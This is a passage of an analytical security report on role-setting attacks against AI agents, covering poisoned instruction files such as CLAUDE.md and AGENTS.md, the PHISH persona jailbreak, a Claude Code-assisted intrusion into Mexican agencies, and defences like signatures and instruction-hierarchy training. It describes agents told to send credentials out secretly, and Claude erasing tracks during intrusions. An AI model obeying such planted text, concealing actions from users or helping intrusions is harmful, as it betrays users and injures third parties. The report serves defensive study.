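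NVIDIA's narrower point is that the library can make the agent write the harmful change and misdescribe it to reviewers. The demonstration supports this as a possibility, but it is a single example without a success rate. A reviewer who read the few lines of code would have seen both the pause and the comment, but might miss them in a large change.

### Files collected from the wild

Google's VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files, provides broader but less detailed evidence. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) reports that uploads of skill files (agent add-ons) with risky or malicious instructions have risen steadily since the start of 2026. One file contains instructions for the agent to send login keys to an outside address as "maintenance", and not to tell the user because it might cause confusion. Nearly two months after the file appeared,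 no antivirus product had flagged it.

An upload proves that a file exists, but not that an agent obeyed it or that anyone planted it on a victim's system. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra caution that the increase includes files that may be harmless. They work for Google, and their article promotes the Google tool that identified the samples.

They also found two settings files that redirect Claude Code's traffic to little-known intermediaries, much as the file in Forever's test did. Some users may install such files on purpose to get cheaper access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that sold discounted access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Victims of that scheme would have changed the setting themselves, without anyone tricking the agent.

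Some attackers bypass the model's judgement. Vaughan (2026) lists 15 coding agents that Miasma, an openly published malware toolkit, can target. For 13 of them, including Codex and Claude Code, the toolkit plants hooks, which are commands that the agent's software runs automatically at set moments, so the model has no chance to refuse them. For the other two, Cursor and Windsurf, it uses configuration files such as rule files instead. An attacker who can write to the right file has good reason to prefer a hook to an instruction, which the model might refuse.

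### The intrusions into Mexican government bodies

An instruction file can also help someone who attacks from their own computer. Check Point Research describes one person who used Claude Code to break into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The affected data included tax records, civil registry data and patient files. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attacker's conversations with Claude while searching publicly accessible material for signs of hacking. The recovered records contain 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands that the AI ran, from 34 sessions.

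The attacker began with an ordinary role-play jailbreak, telling Claude to act as an elite hacker in a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays people who find flaws in its systems. When he added orders to delete logs and hide the command history, Claude objected that people in a real bug bounty document their actions and don't need to hide them, according to a transcript that Gambit supplied. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker then stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, after which the attacks went ahead.

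According to Check Point Research, the attacker pasted a long guide to penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) into the project's CLAUDE.md. Claude Code loaded the file at the start of each later session, so he did not have to repeat the jailbreak.

The evidence that CLAUDE.md played a part in the attack is weaker than the evidence for the intrusions. Check Point Research retells a case that others investigated, and Check Point's company blog credits the findings to Gambit. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), based on a separate analysis of files from the attacker's server, attributes Claude's cooperation to the hacker role and repeated rewording, and does not mention CLAUDE.md. Both accounts could be true if the role-play worked in the early conversations and the file carried the same framing into later ones.

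### What the attacker gained from CLAUDE.md

Putting the guide in CLAUDE.md gave it no more authority than if the attacker had typed it as a user, so Check Point Research overstates the effect when it argues that such files redefine a model's behaviour "at the architecture level". The file did make the guide persist across sessions. Each new session also started without Claude's earlier refusals in view, which may have helped the attacker as much as the guide did.

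The file did not make Claude comply with every request either. An Anthropic representative told reporters that the hacker probed Claude continuously until he got past its safeguards, and that Claude still refused some demands during the campaign. Anthropic banned the accounts. The company's reported comments do not mention CLAUDE.md.

Check Point Research's best evidence that the file influenced Claude comes from a civil registry server that the attacker had fully taken over. In later sessions, without being specifically asked, Claude extracted stored password data and altered timestamps to cover its tracks, which was consistent with the guide. However, there were no comparable sessions without the file, and an agent that believed it was running a penetration test might have taken the same steps. The attacker also stayed closely involved, sending an average of 32 prompts per session, and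 Claude ran about five commands for each prompt.

The attacker also used OpenAI's models. Gambit says he turned to ChatGPT when Claude got stuck, and Check Point Research says he used GPT-4.1 to analyse stolen data and used its output to set new tasks for Claude. OpenAI says its tools refused his attempts to break its usage policies. OpenAI's account conflicts less with the other two if its models treated the analysis of server data as ordinary work.

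The extent of the damage is also disputed. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no recent breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. But Oasis Security also estimates that the attacker stole about 150 gigabytes of data, and it found government databases on the attacker's server, which makes it hard to doubt that serious intrusions took place.

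### Cover stories in other operations

An earlier criminal had used CLAUDE.md in much the same way. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a person who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. His CLAUDE.md contained a cover story about security testing under official support contracts, along with attack methods and rules for choosing targets.

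Anthropic plays down the file, calling it "simply a preferential guide", and stresses that Claude Code made tactical and strategic decisions itself. Check Point Research treats a similar file as a lasting jailbreak. Each company has an interest in its own interpretation, since Anthropic makes the model and Check Point sells protection against such attacks. Both descriptions can be partly right, because a false claim of permission may affect whether the model helps, while the methods and target rules affect how it helps. Neither company has published a comparison of the same requests with and without the file.

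The closest thing to a test is a demonstration from April 2026. LayerX changed a few lines in one project file and got Claude Code to attack LayerX's own test site and steal credentials from it. According to Cybersecurity360, the agent treated the test as authorised because of those lines. The test was in fact authorised, since LayerX owned the site. But a criminal could write the same lines about someone else's site, and the model would have little basis for distinguishing the two cases.

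Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes a packaged "Claude Code Jailbreak" shared on criminal forums, which uses CLAUDE.md to redefine the agent's role and suppress its safety rules. Screenshots appear to show the jailbreak producing malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but Check Point Research presents them only as claims. Forum users also complained that simple jailbreak prompts had become hard to find, which gives them a reason to try configuration files. In July, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) called a planted configuration file the durable way around a model's safeguards. The published cases show that criminals use these files, but there are too few cases to show how reliably the files work.

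Some sellers build the role into a product, so the buyer never sees it. EvilTokens, a phishing service that Check Point Research examined, runs stolen emails through Llama models to find payment details and write fraudulent messages. Its prompts give the model the role of an "authorized red team security analyst", meaning someone hired to imitate an attacker. The cover story is almost the same as in the Mexican and extortion cases, although EvilTokens is not a coding agent.

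Attackers also use standing files to keep their work consistent between sessions. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so each session could continue the last. Propaganda operations reused files of political doctrine almost word for word over hundreds of sessions. This kept their output consistent even when the people producing it did not know one another, which is also why companies use shared instruction files.

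Standing instructions did not guarantee that the model would comply with every request. One operator in the Central African Republic used them, along with templates, to produce pro-Russian radio and news content with Claude. When he asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, it refused, and he switched to claims from anonymous sources.

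## How role-setting attacks differ from jailbreaks and prompt injection

Security companies disagree about what to call an attack through an instruction file. Backslash Security classed an attack on Codex as indirect prompt injection through a file the agent trusts. Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking* rejects that label as too narrow, because the company argues that such a file can redefine what the agent is trying to do. In its demonstration, a harmless-looking AGENTS.md got the coding agent in VS Code to email internal data to an outsider.

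A poisoned role setting doesn't fit the usual definitions of jailbreaking or prompt injection well. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people often used it when they meant jailbreaking. In his definitions, as quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, a jailbreak attacks the safety filters built into a model, while a prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted input. A poisoned role setting can work without attacking the safety filters, and it puts the attacker's text in the part of the prompt that the application treats as trusted, while the honest user's request is in the untrusted part.

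### Five cases compared

The table compares a persona jailbreak typed by a user with four other attacks. One is the Reddit post that Li and colleagues used to send a web agent to a fake shop. Two are instruction files: the CLAUDE.md reported in the Mexican intrusions and the AGENTS.md that Forever Security found in a Downloads folder. The last is PHISH, which Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues designed to shift a model's persona through user messages alone (*Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, 2026).

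| | Typed persona | Reddit post | PHISH | Intruder's CLAUDE.md | AGENTS.md in Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | A stranger | Anyone who can add user messages | The agent's owner | A stranger |
| Main victim | Third parties | The user | The deployer and its users | Government agencies | The user |
| Where the text sits | The request | A web page | The conversation | An instruction file | An instruction file |
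| Does anyone ask for harm? | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rule the model must break | The provider's safety rules | Web pages have no authority | The deployer's order to keep its persona | The provider's safety rules | None about whom to obey, only those against harm |
| How long it lasts | One conversation | One task, unless the agent saves the text | The rest of the conversation | Every session in the project | Every session in the folder, and longer once the agent changes its settings |
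| Who can see the text | The user and the provider | Anyone who opens the post | Anyone who reads the conversation | The intruder and the provider | Anyone who opens the file |
| Access needed | A user account | A Reddit account | The user's side of the conversation | His own computer and account | A way to save one text file |

### The same persona in two places

A customer who pastes Zhang and colleagues' playful persona into a message to a shop's assistant is using an ordinary jailbreak. It affects only his conversation, and he has to ask for something harmful before the assistant can help him do harm. If someone puts the same sentences in the shop's system prompt, every customer gets the altered assistant, although none of them chose the persona and most can't read it.

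Moving a persona from the user's message to the system prompt affects individual replies more in some models than in others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, personas reduced GPT-4o-mini's refusals more when placed in the system prompt, but position made little difference on GPT-4o. Storing a persona therefore mainly changes how many requests it affects and which users' requests they are.

Storing the text doesn't always affect other people's requests, however. The intruder in the Mexican case was his agent's only user, so his CLAUDE.md mostly saved him from repeating his instructions. His attack is best understood as a jailbreak that reloads at the start of each session. The same is true of someone who installs ChatDev and rewrites its roles to get help with a crime, as Tian and colleagues did in their experiment.

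The difference is much greater when the attacker and the user are different people. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 affected people who had asked about baseball. Their questions were harmless, so the model had no reason to refuse them.

### Obeying the wrong person correctly

A prompt injection succeeds when a model treats text in a web page or email as having authority it should not have. The wording of that text affects whether the attack works, because models infer a text's source partly from its style. In research on role confusion quoted by Willison (2026), changing the style of injected text but not its meaning cut average attack success from 61% to 10%.

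An attacker who can write to the role setting has less need to imitate authority, because the model already treats text there as authoritative. A model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly would ignore instructions in a hostile web page but obey a poisoned system prompt, unless it recognised the harm. Better training on the hierarchy can still help indirectly, by stopping the agent from editing its own files on instructions from a web page.

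Attacks sometimes fail because the model recognises the harm. Codex, for example, refused a short request to install the package named in the Downloads file. A false backup address in USER.md gives the model far fewer signs of harm.

### Has the attacker already won?

The main objection to treating these attacks as a separate class is that anyone who can write an agent's configuration already controls the agent. OpenClaw's developers take roughly this position. Their *Security trust model* counts anyone who can modify the software's settings folder as a trusted operator, and they close reports of prompt injection that don't bypass a login, a policy or a sandbox. *docs(security): clarify workspace memory trust boundary* says that anyone who can edit MEMORY.md has "already crossed" the trust boundary, so a report that an attacker planted text there is out of scope.

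Makers of coding agents have given similar answers. OpenAI told NVIDIA that the AGENTS.md file NVIDIA had planted added little to the risk from a malicious library. When PromptArmor, a security company, reported that a project's configuration files could run code as soon as Codex loaded them, OpenAI replied that the user had already accepted the risk. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever Security's findings about their built-in browsers on similar grounds. A malicious project could read the whole disk after one click, but the user had first agreed to trust it.

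That agreement is weak evidence of informed consent. According to PromptArmor's *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files*, the Codex dialog warns about prompt injection, but accepting it lets the project's configuration load. Gal Weizman of Forever Security told Help Net Security that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise. Both companies benefit when people take their findings seriously, but users who must accept a warning before starting work will probably accept most such warnings.

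The objection is strongest when the attacker can already run programs as the user, as NVIDIA's malicious library could, because he then has most of what he needs. Using the agent still helped the library hide the change. It created AGENTS.md as an untracked file, which source control was not recording, so the file would not normally appear among the changes a reviewer checks.

The objection is much weaker when the attacker can only place text. A website that saves AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder cannot run a program there without the user's approval, but the agent can, and it turns the text into commands. According to MITRE's *Local AI Agent*, an attacker who controls an agent's behaviour gains the same access as the agent, which can mean complete control of the machine. By default, OpenClaw lets an agent with a single trusted owner run commands on the computer without asking for approval.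 One sentence in an identity file can therefore let an attacker run commands through the agent that they could not run themselves.

An attacker may not need to write to the settings file himself, because OpenClaw agents edit their own files and he can influence what they write. In Wang and colleagues' tests on OpenClaw, this raised the average rate of harmful actions from 24.6% to 64.3%.

OpenClaw's developers have accepted part of this argument. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 2026.4.23. The agent could change OpenClaw's configuration through a tool that blocked changes to a list of protected settings, but the developers had not updated the list as they added settings. A model under an attacker's influence could therefore make lasting changes to how the software ran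 commands or forwarded login details. The advisory rates the flaw as high severity because the agent, unlike the owner, is not trusted under OpenClaw's security model.

The developers replaced the list of blocked settings with a short list of permitted ones. The agent can still change some prompt and model settings, so the fix doesn't block every way to change the role setting. Under OpenClaw's policy, a false entry in USER.md would probably not count as a vulnerability if the agent was allowed to make the edit. That is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, but the owner could still lose data or money.

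### Plain text and willing victims

Instruction files can also pass controls built for programs other than the operating system's approval prompt. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report that scanners for known malicious patterns often find nothing in such files. They describe a skill file containing instructions for an agent to steal Windows credentials and gain higher privileges. Only a few antivirus products flagged it, even though its purpose was written openly under a disclaimer about authorised use.

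Other kinds of files share this problem. Backslash Security compares instruction files to a Makefile, a text file of commands for building a program, which can also do damage if it comes from a stranger. Unlike a Makefile, which contains commands in a fixed language, an instruction file can state an aim in ordinary prose and leave the agent to work out the commands. This gives a scanner fewer patterns to match, but it also makes the attacker less certain of what the agent will do.

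People may also install the hostile text themselves, so the attacker needs no prior access to their computers. On 1 February 2026, Levi found nine malicious skills by one author on ClawdHub, a marketplace for agent add-ons, with about 6,880 downloads in total. The download count doesn't show how many agents were compromised, and skills differ from identity files, but the case shows that many people will take instructions for their agents from strangers. This answers the claim that an attacker who can plant hostile text has already won, but it doesn't show that the attack is new, because criminals have long spread ordinary malware in similar ways.

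The other part of the objection, that planted text often arrives by prompt injection, is correct, but the injection and the planted text are separate stages of an attack. MITRE's *AI Agent* describes how an attacker can use prompt injection to change an agent's behaviour and a modified configuration to keep control of it. The false backup address on OpenClaw fits this pattern. Blocking the injected prompt would prevent both stages. Once the entry is in the file, blocking further injections doesn't remove it, so someone has to find and delete it.

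Role-setting attacks differ from jailbreaks and prompt injection in where the attacker's text ends up and whose requests it affects. They use the same methods to deliver the text and get the model to follow it. Treating them as a separate class is useful for attacks on other people's agents, but much less so when attackers use their own agents, because the settings file is then mainly a convenient place to store a jailbreak.

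### PHISH: changing the persona through conversation

PHISH falls between these categories because it changes an agent's persona without changing its role setting. Sandhan and colleagues used the system prompt to give each model a persona based on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The sample prompt described a friendly, assertive and cheerful persona and included an instruction to keep it even if a user maliciously tried to change it.

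The attacker then sent a user message containing 100 to 150 statements from a personality test, with answers already filled in to describe the opposite character. To make an agreeable model disagreeable, for instance, the attacker would mark a statement about having a soft heart as very inaccurate. The message contained no instruction to change, but language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so the model answered later questions in a similar way.

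The researchers measured the model's traits before and after with three personality tests, scoring each trait from 1 to 5. Their measure of success, STIR, is

STIR = 100 / (4|*T*|) × Σ max(0, *d*ᵢ(*P*ᵢ,after − *P*ᵢ,before))

*T* is the set of traits the attacker targets, *P*ᵢ is the score for trait *i*, and *d*ᵢ is 1 if the attacker wants to raise that score and −1 if the goal is to lower it. If the attacker targets only agreeableness and it falls from 5 to 2, STIR is 75. STIR measures the size of the shift, not the share of attempts that succeed.

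The table gives the scores on one of the tests, the 44-item Big Five Inventory, alongside scores for the best of the eight other methods the researchers tried.

| Model | PHISH | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.58 | 92.46 |
| GPT-4o | 89.94 | 89.90 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 82.28 | 82.20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.31 | 71.89 |
| o3-mini | 76.72 | 91.31 |
| MedGemma-27B | 70.83 | 72.08 |
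| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.78 | 80.63 |
| ChatHaruhi | 44.97 | 54.26 |

Sandhan and colleagues write that PHISH was the best method on most models and tests, but in their own figures it led in ten of the 24 combinations of model and test. On this test, it led on four of the eight models, twice by less than a tenth of a point. The models are also old now. Still, the shifts were large on nearly all of them, while filling the context with unrelated text never scored above 7 on this test.

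PHISH's indirect method can change a model's persona when an open order fails. In the DAN attack used for comparison, a user openly ordered the model to take on the opposite persona. The order had no effect on GPT-4o, scoring 0, while PHISH almost reversed the model's persona. On Llama 4 Maverick, however, the open order worked better than PHISH.

The content of the answers mattered in further tests. When the researchers tried to lower extraversion with ten relevant questions, random answers cut the score from 100 to between 10 and 40, while answers about a different but related trait cut it to between 1 and 10. On GPT-4o, the targeted trait shifted further as the attacker sent more messages, each with five more examples. Other traits moved as well. Openness, for example, had a correlation of 0.94 with extraversion, compared with 0.43 in people.

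### How much PHISH changes behaviour

The main results probably overstate how much the agent's character changes. The attack is a completed personality questionnaire and the test is a similar questionnaire, so a model could continue the pattern of answers without behaving very differently when a student asks for help.

Sandhan and colleagues checked this on four of the models with 30 to 45 scenarios in mental health support, tutoring and customer service. Human judges and GPT-5 rated how well the replies expressed each trait, and their ratings agreed closely. The shifts reached only about 30% on the more vulnerable models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and were smaller on GPT-4o and Gemini. Performance on reasoning tests fell by one to six points, so a deployer watching only for wrong answers might miss the attack. Warnings in the prompt, examples of the correct persona and paraphrasing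 the user's message all gave some protection, but none worked reliably as the researchers added more hostile examples.

These experiments measured the model's personality, not whether it wrote malicious code, leaked data or helped with crime. A tutor that becomes cold and careless can harm a student, but if the attacker is the tutor's only user, he mostly affects his own lesson. To affect someone else, he has to get messages into that person's conversation. Sandhan and colleagues suggest he could do this by misusing the programming interface or compromising a connected service. With that access, he could also try sending a harmful request directly.

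MITRE's closest category for PHISH is context poisoning in a thread, or one continuing conversation. Zenity, a security company that helped MITRE write these entries, notes that such changes last for the rest of the thread, which may run over several sessions, whereas poisoned memory carries over into new chats. PHISH would become a role-setting attack if an agent wrote its altered character into a file such as SOUL.md. Sandhan and colleagues did not test whether this would happen, because they gave their models no files to edit.

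## Defences when an agent is configured

Defenders can restrict who writes an agent's role setting, inspect the text before the agent loads it, train the model to be less influenced by the text, add warnings to it, or check the agent's actions. The right choice depends on the attacker, because an attacker who configures their own agent can switch off every defence except the provider's.

### Permissions, signatures and review

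File permissions can block changes to a file even if a prompt persuades the agent to attempt them. To protect SOUL.md this way, the owner has to run the agent under a separate account that can read the file but not write to it. An agent that has a command shell and runs under the owner's account can usually change the permissions.

A digital signature lets software detect changes to a file, wherever it is stored. The owner uses a secret key to compute a code from the file's contents, and the agent's software checks the code before loading the file. The check fails if even one character has changed. A signature check would have stopped the AGENTS.md file that Forever Security found in a Downloads folder, because whoever planted it did not have the owner's key. It would also have stopped the false backup address in OpenClaw's USER.md, provided that the agent could not use the key itself. It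 would probably not have stopped PackHallu, because a developer who willingly adopts a poisoned rule file would sign it too. It also would not have stopped the hostile Amazon Q update, which went out through Amazon's own release process. These judgements are based on how each attack worked, not on tests of signatures.

Review requires a second person to approve a change. After an unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025, xAI promised stricter review and began publishing the prompts. Whoever made that edit had bypassed the existing review, so a stricter policy would help only if the software refused to deploy unreviewed prompts. Publication lets outsiders notice a change after it happens. In July, journalists could tell when the line about "politically incorrect" claims was added because the prompt was public. Publication did not prevent Grok's hateful posts that month, however. A published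 prompt is also good evidence only if it matches the one the model is running.

Reviewers can also approve a harmful text in good faith. A reviewer looking for malice could easily approve an instruction to reply like a human and match the tone of a post. Testing a new prompt on hostile conversations before release would be a better safeguard. The ablations xAI ran after the July episode were a test of this kind.

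### Asking the agent to guard its own files

Wang and colleagues, who poisoned OpenClaw's identity files, also tried to protect them. They added instructions to AGENTS.md telling the agent to show the user any change that could affect later sessions and wait for approval before writing it. The instructions called for special care with email addresses, web addresses and actions the agent would later carry out automatically. The researchers call this file protection, but the model could ignore the instructions and still write to the files.

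The test of file protection used the malicious edits from the main experiment and a matched set of legitimate ones, such as recording a refund policy or a contact's details. Each cell gives the share of edits the agent wrote without file protection, then with it.

| Model | Malicious edits | Legitimate edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% → 16.8% | 100% → 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% → 0% | 100% → 0.5% |
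| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% → 0% | 100% → 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% → 3.2% | 100% → 10.0% |
| Average | 87.0% → 5.0% | 100% → about 6% |

Suppose an agent with these average rates receives 1,000 proposed edits, of which 10 are malicious.

| | Without file protection | With file protection |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious edits written | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate edits written | 990 | 61 |
| Legitimate edits not written | 0 | 929 |
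| Malicious share of all written edits | 0.87% | 0.81% |

File protection stops about eight malicious edits and holds up 929 legitimate ones, or roughly 113 for each malicious edit stopped. The malicious share of the edits that get through hardly changes, so the protection makes the agent less likely to make any edit but not much better at telling malicious edits from legitimate ones. Sonnet even wrote malicious edits slightly more often than legitimate ones.

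Wang and colleagues conclude that current models cannot reliably distinguish the two. The results fit that conclusion, but the instructions also told the agent to wait for approval of any lasting change, whether or not it looked suspicious. The paper describes no step in which an owner gives that approval, so many of the 929 edits may have been left pending because no one responded.

If every unwritten edit required approval, an owner who did answer would receive about 939 requests, including nine or ten malicious ones. After approving hundreds of harmless changes, many people would probably approve a false backup address too. Asking only about new addresses, contacts and payment habits would mean fewer requests, but the researchers did not test a narrower rule.

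OpenClaw's later design keeps web material out of USER.md, so it relies less on the model's judgement. However, it may not stop edits requested through the owner's messaging account.

### Filters and scanners

Tian and colleagues proposed, but did not build or test, filters that would examine agents' roles and block harmful ones before they could influence other agents. Such a filter could probably catch their handwritten company description, which openly committed the staff to giving dangerous and illegal advice. But the model's provider would have to run the filter on its own servers, because someone who installs ChatDev to commit a crime could remove a filter from their own copy. The provider of an open model cannot do this when people run the model on their own computers.

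Many harmful role settings, such as a chatty persona, a call for strong opinions or a false backup address, contain much less that a filter could detect.

Scanners that catch more attacks also tend to raise more false alarms. The detector that missed the fewest of PackHallu's poisoned files raised the most false alarms. A search for invisible characters avoids much of this trade-off because it does not require interpreting the text. It would have caught Pillar Security's hidden instructions, but an attacker can evade it by using visible text.

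Attackers can also test their text on a scanner before using it. They could use the scanner's verdict in an automated search such as the Evil Geniuses loop. PackHallu's search did not do this, so the scanners might do worse against an attacker who did.

### Training the instruction hierarchy

Providers can train a model to follow the instruction hierarchy more reliably. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe how they did this at OpenAI with GPT-5-Mini. Each training task contains a simple high-ranking instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, and a gap for a lower-ranking message. A second model, which has no safety guardrails, fills the gap with an attack, tries it on the model in training and revises it. The model in training then answers the final version several times, and a short program scores each answer.

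The researchers used programs for grading because a model can learn to fool another model that grades it. They kept the instructions easy so that a failure would reflect a poor choice between instructions, not a lack of ability. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, such as one for a password that the higher-ranking instruction described as not confidential. Without these requests, the model could have earned high scores by refusing anything that mentioned a password. When the researchers left them out, the model's average score on tests for excessive refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

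The table shows how often the model did the right thing in several tests. In OpenAI's ordering, the deployer's role setting is a developer message, which ranks below the provider's system message.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| User conflicts with the provider | 84% | 95% |
| User conflicts with the developer | 83% | 95% |
| Developer conflicts with the provider | 86% | 86% |
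| Prompt injection in agents (OpenAI's internal test) | 44% | 100% |
| Prompt injection (CyberSecEval 2) | 88% | 91% |

The internal injection test used a fixed set of attacks, so a perfect score does not mean that the model resists new ones. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success, and let them refine their attempts. They succeeded against the original model on 36.2% of tasks and against the trained one on 11.7%. Adding a monitor that checked each answer reduced this to 7.1%. An automated attacker that trained against a fixed copy of the model succeeded more often as training continued, although the monitor slowed its progress.

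The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary use. Evaluators preferred the original model's answers to those of OpenAI's older o1 model 71% of the time, and the trained model's answers 66% of the time. Scores on science and maths tests barely changed.

Later research suggests that the conflicts used in training don't have to resemble attacks. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) used pairs of text-processing tasks. In one pair, the system message told the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user told it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. Training two models to prefer the system message's task improved their results on four benchmarks with conflicts they had not seen, and their general performance stayed about the same.

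Such benchmarks are an imperfect guide to agents. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that the tool tests in an earlier benchmark, IHEval, supply the tool calls and results in advance, so the model never acts in an environment that changes in response. An agent's resistance may also weaken after release. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (2026) reports that personal agents became more vulnerable to injected instructions as they learned from user feedback, even when no attacker had poisoned what they learned.

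Hierarchy training should help most when the attacker's text comes from a low-authority source, such as a web page. It is much less useful once that text is in the role setting.

### Why the hierarchy trusts a poisoned role setting

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the idealised view of the instruction hierarchy, in which a strong system prompt takes priority over users and other sources of text. That view assumes the system prompt itself is benign.

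Guo and colleagues express the hierarchy as a procedure. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let *Cᵢ* be the responses that the *i*-th source's instructions allow, starting with the highest-ranking source. At each step,

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁ ∩ *Cᵢ*, if at least one response is in both sets

*Bᵢ* = *Bᵢ*₋₁, otherwise.

The model therefore follows an instruction if it is compatible with everything above it, and ignores it if it is not.

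Suppose the provider's rules forbid malicious code, and an attacker has added an instruction to the developer message telling the model to import his package. The provider's rules limit the model to *B*₁, the programs it does not recognise as malicious. The attacker's instruction narrows these to *B*₂, the ones that import his package. If the user asks for a chart, the model chooses a program from *B*₂ that draws one. If the user insists on using only the real package, no program in *B*₂ satisfies the request, so the model ignores the user. The model has followed the procedure correctly, but the procedure takes each message's rank as given and does not check who wrote it.

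More training on the same procedure cannot add that check, and it may strengthen the attack. After Guo and colleagues' training, the model sided with the developer against the user in 95% of conflicts, up from 83%. An honest user would therefore be less likely to overrule a poisoned developer message.

Some common additions have the same weakness. The sandwich defence repeats the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking one, so if the role setting is poisoned, it would repeat the attacker's instruction. Guo and colleagues' monitor checks the conversation to see whether the answer follows the hierarchy. An answer that obeys a poisoned developer message follows the hierarchy, so the monitor would have no basis for flagging it unless the message also broke a higher rule.

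Detecting a poisoned role setting therefore requires information outside the ranking, such as a valid signature, a record of who made the last edit, or the owner's knowledge of his own backup address. A model can also detect that an order looks harmful, as Claude Code did in some of the PackHallu tests, but an attacker can write one that looks ordinary.

### Rules that no deployer can override

Provider rules limit what a role setting can authorise, whoever wrote it. They are among the few defences that also apply to criminals who configure their own agents. For example, Claude refused some of the Mexican intruder's demands despite the instructions in his CLAUDE.md file.

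Guo and colleagues tested this approach by placing a detailed safety policy in the system message and sending difficult user requests. With the policy in place, training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7% without making the model less helpful on these requests. But these requests came from users, and a poisoned role setting would instead put the developer's instructions in conflict with the provider's. This was the only type of conflict in their tests on which training brought no improvement, and the model still followed the provider's instructions 86% of the time. The paper describes notable gains across all these evaluations and does not discuss the exception.

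These rules also have to leave deployers room to run their businesses. A provider can forbid malware, but it cannot sensibly forbid every instruction to use a particular package, send files to a backup address or adopt a blunt tone. The model has to recognise when a particular instruction like these is harmful.

### Making role-playing models safer

Companies that build role-playing products want a model to act as a villain without helping anyone commit a crime. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 95 models, each for one role, and found that this training made them noticeably less safe, especially in villainous roles. They proposed a safer training method, SaRFT, but companies usually cannot apply it to another firm's closed model.

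Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, instead add safety notes to the prompt. One LLM invents requests to exploit a character's traits, and another answers in character. When an answer is unsafe or out of character, the system revises its notes. The notes contain general safety rules, rules for the character (such as how a villain would decline a request) and examples of good answers. For each new request, the system selects relevant notes and adds them to the role.

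The system scores an answer by multiplying its safety score by its score for consistency with the character. A flat refusal that is out of character therefore gets a low score. For example, an answer that scores 1 for safety but 0.2 for consistency gets 0.2, while one that scores 0.8 on both gets 0.64.

On Kimi-K2, the notes raised the refusal rate from 85.5% to 95.8% for encrypted harmful requests, and from 39.5% to 60.9% for harmful requests wrapped in computer code. The refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests was already high, so it rose only from 96.1% to 97.4%. The model's role-playing score rose from 24.6 to 35.4. On GPT-5.2, the refusal rate for ordinary harmful requests rose from 97.2% to 97.8%.

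In these tests, the attacker writes the user's requests but does not alter the role. Someone who can rewrite the role could also delete the notes, because both are in the same prompt. Liao and colleagues list a persona jailbreak called AIM among their attacks, but their main table reports jailbreak results only for the encrypted and code-wrapped requests. They also count refusals, which can be a poor measure of harm.

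An attacker who edits text cannot delete a defence built into the model. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a safety-minded role into the model, noting that earlier attempts to prompt models with positive personas brought only limited benefits. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used against persona jailbreaks, also acts inside the model. Both defences require access that ordinary deployers of closed models lack.

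Training a model against known personas may not protect it against new ones. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) aims to make a model respond to the intent of a request regardless of the role it is playing. To find difficult personas for this training, it uses an evolutionary search that gives credit to a persona's ancestors as well as to the persona itself. This search found personas that brought refusals close to zero much sooner than an ordinary genetic algorithm did. In the study's tests of an earlier training method, Self-RedTeam, unfamiliar persona jailbreaks still succeeded 12% to 53% of the time on one of the two models.

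### Warnings in the role setting

A deployer who cannot retrain the model can still add a warning to its prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested three prompt-based defences against the playful personas they had evolved. The first adds a sentence telling the model that it knows right from wrong and does not easily adopt a bad persona, the second has GPT-4o rephrase the persona, and the third uses a prompt that puts safety ahead of other goals. The table shows the refusal rates.

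| | GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | GPT-4o, AdvBench | GPT-4o, TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 98.7% | 84.8% | 99.2% | 90.9% |
| Persona, no defence | 1.3% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
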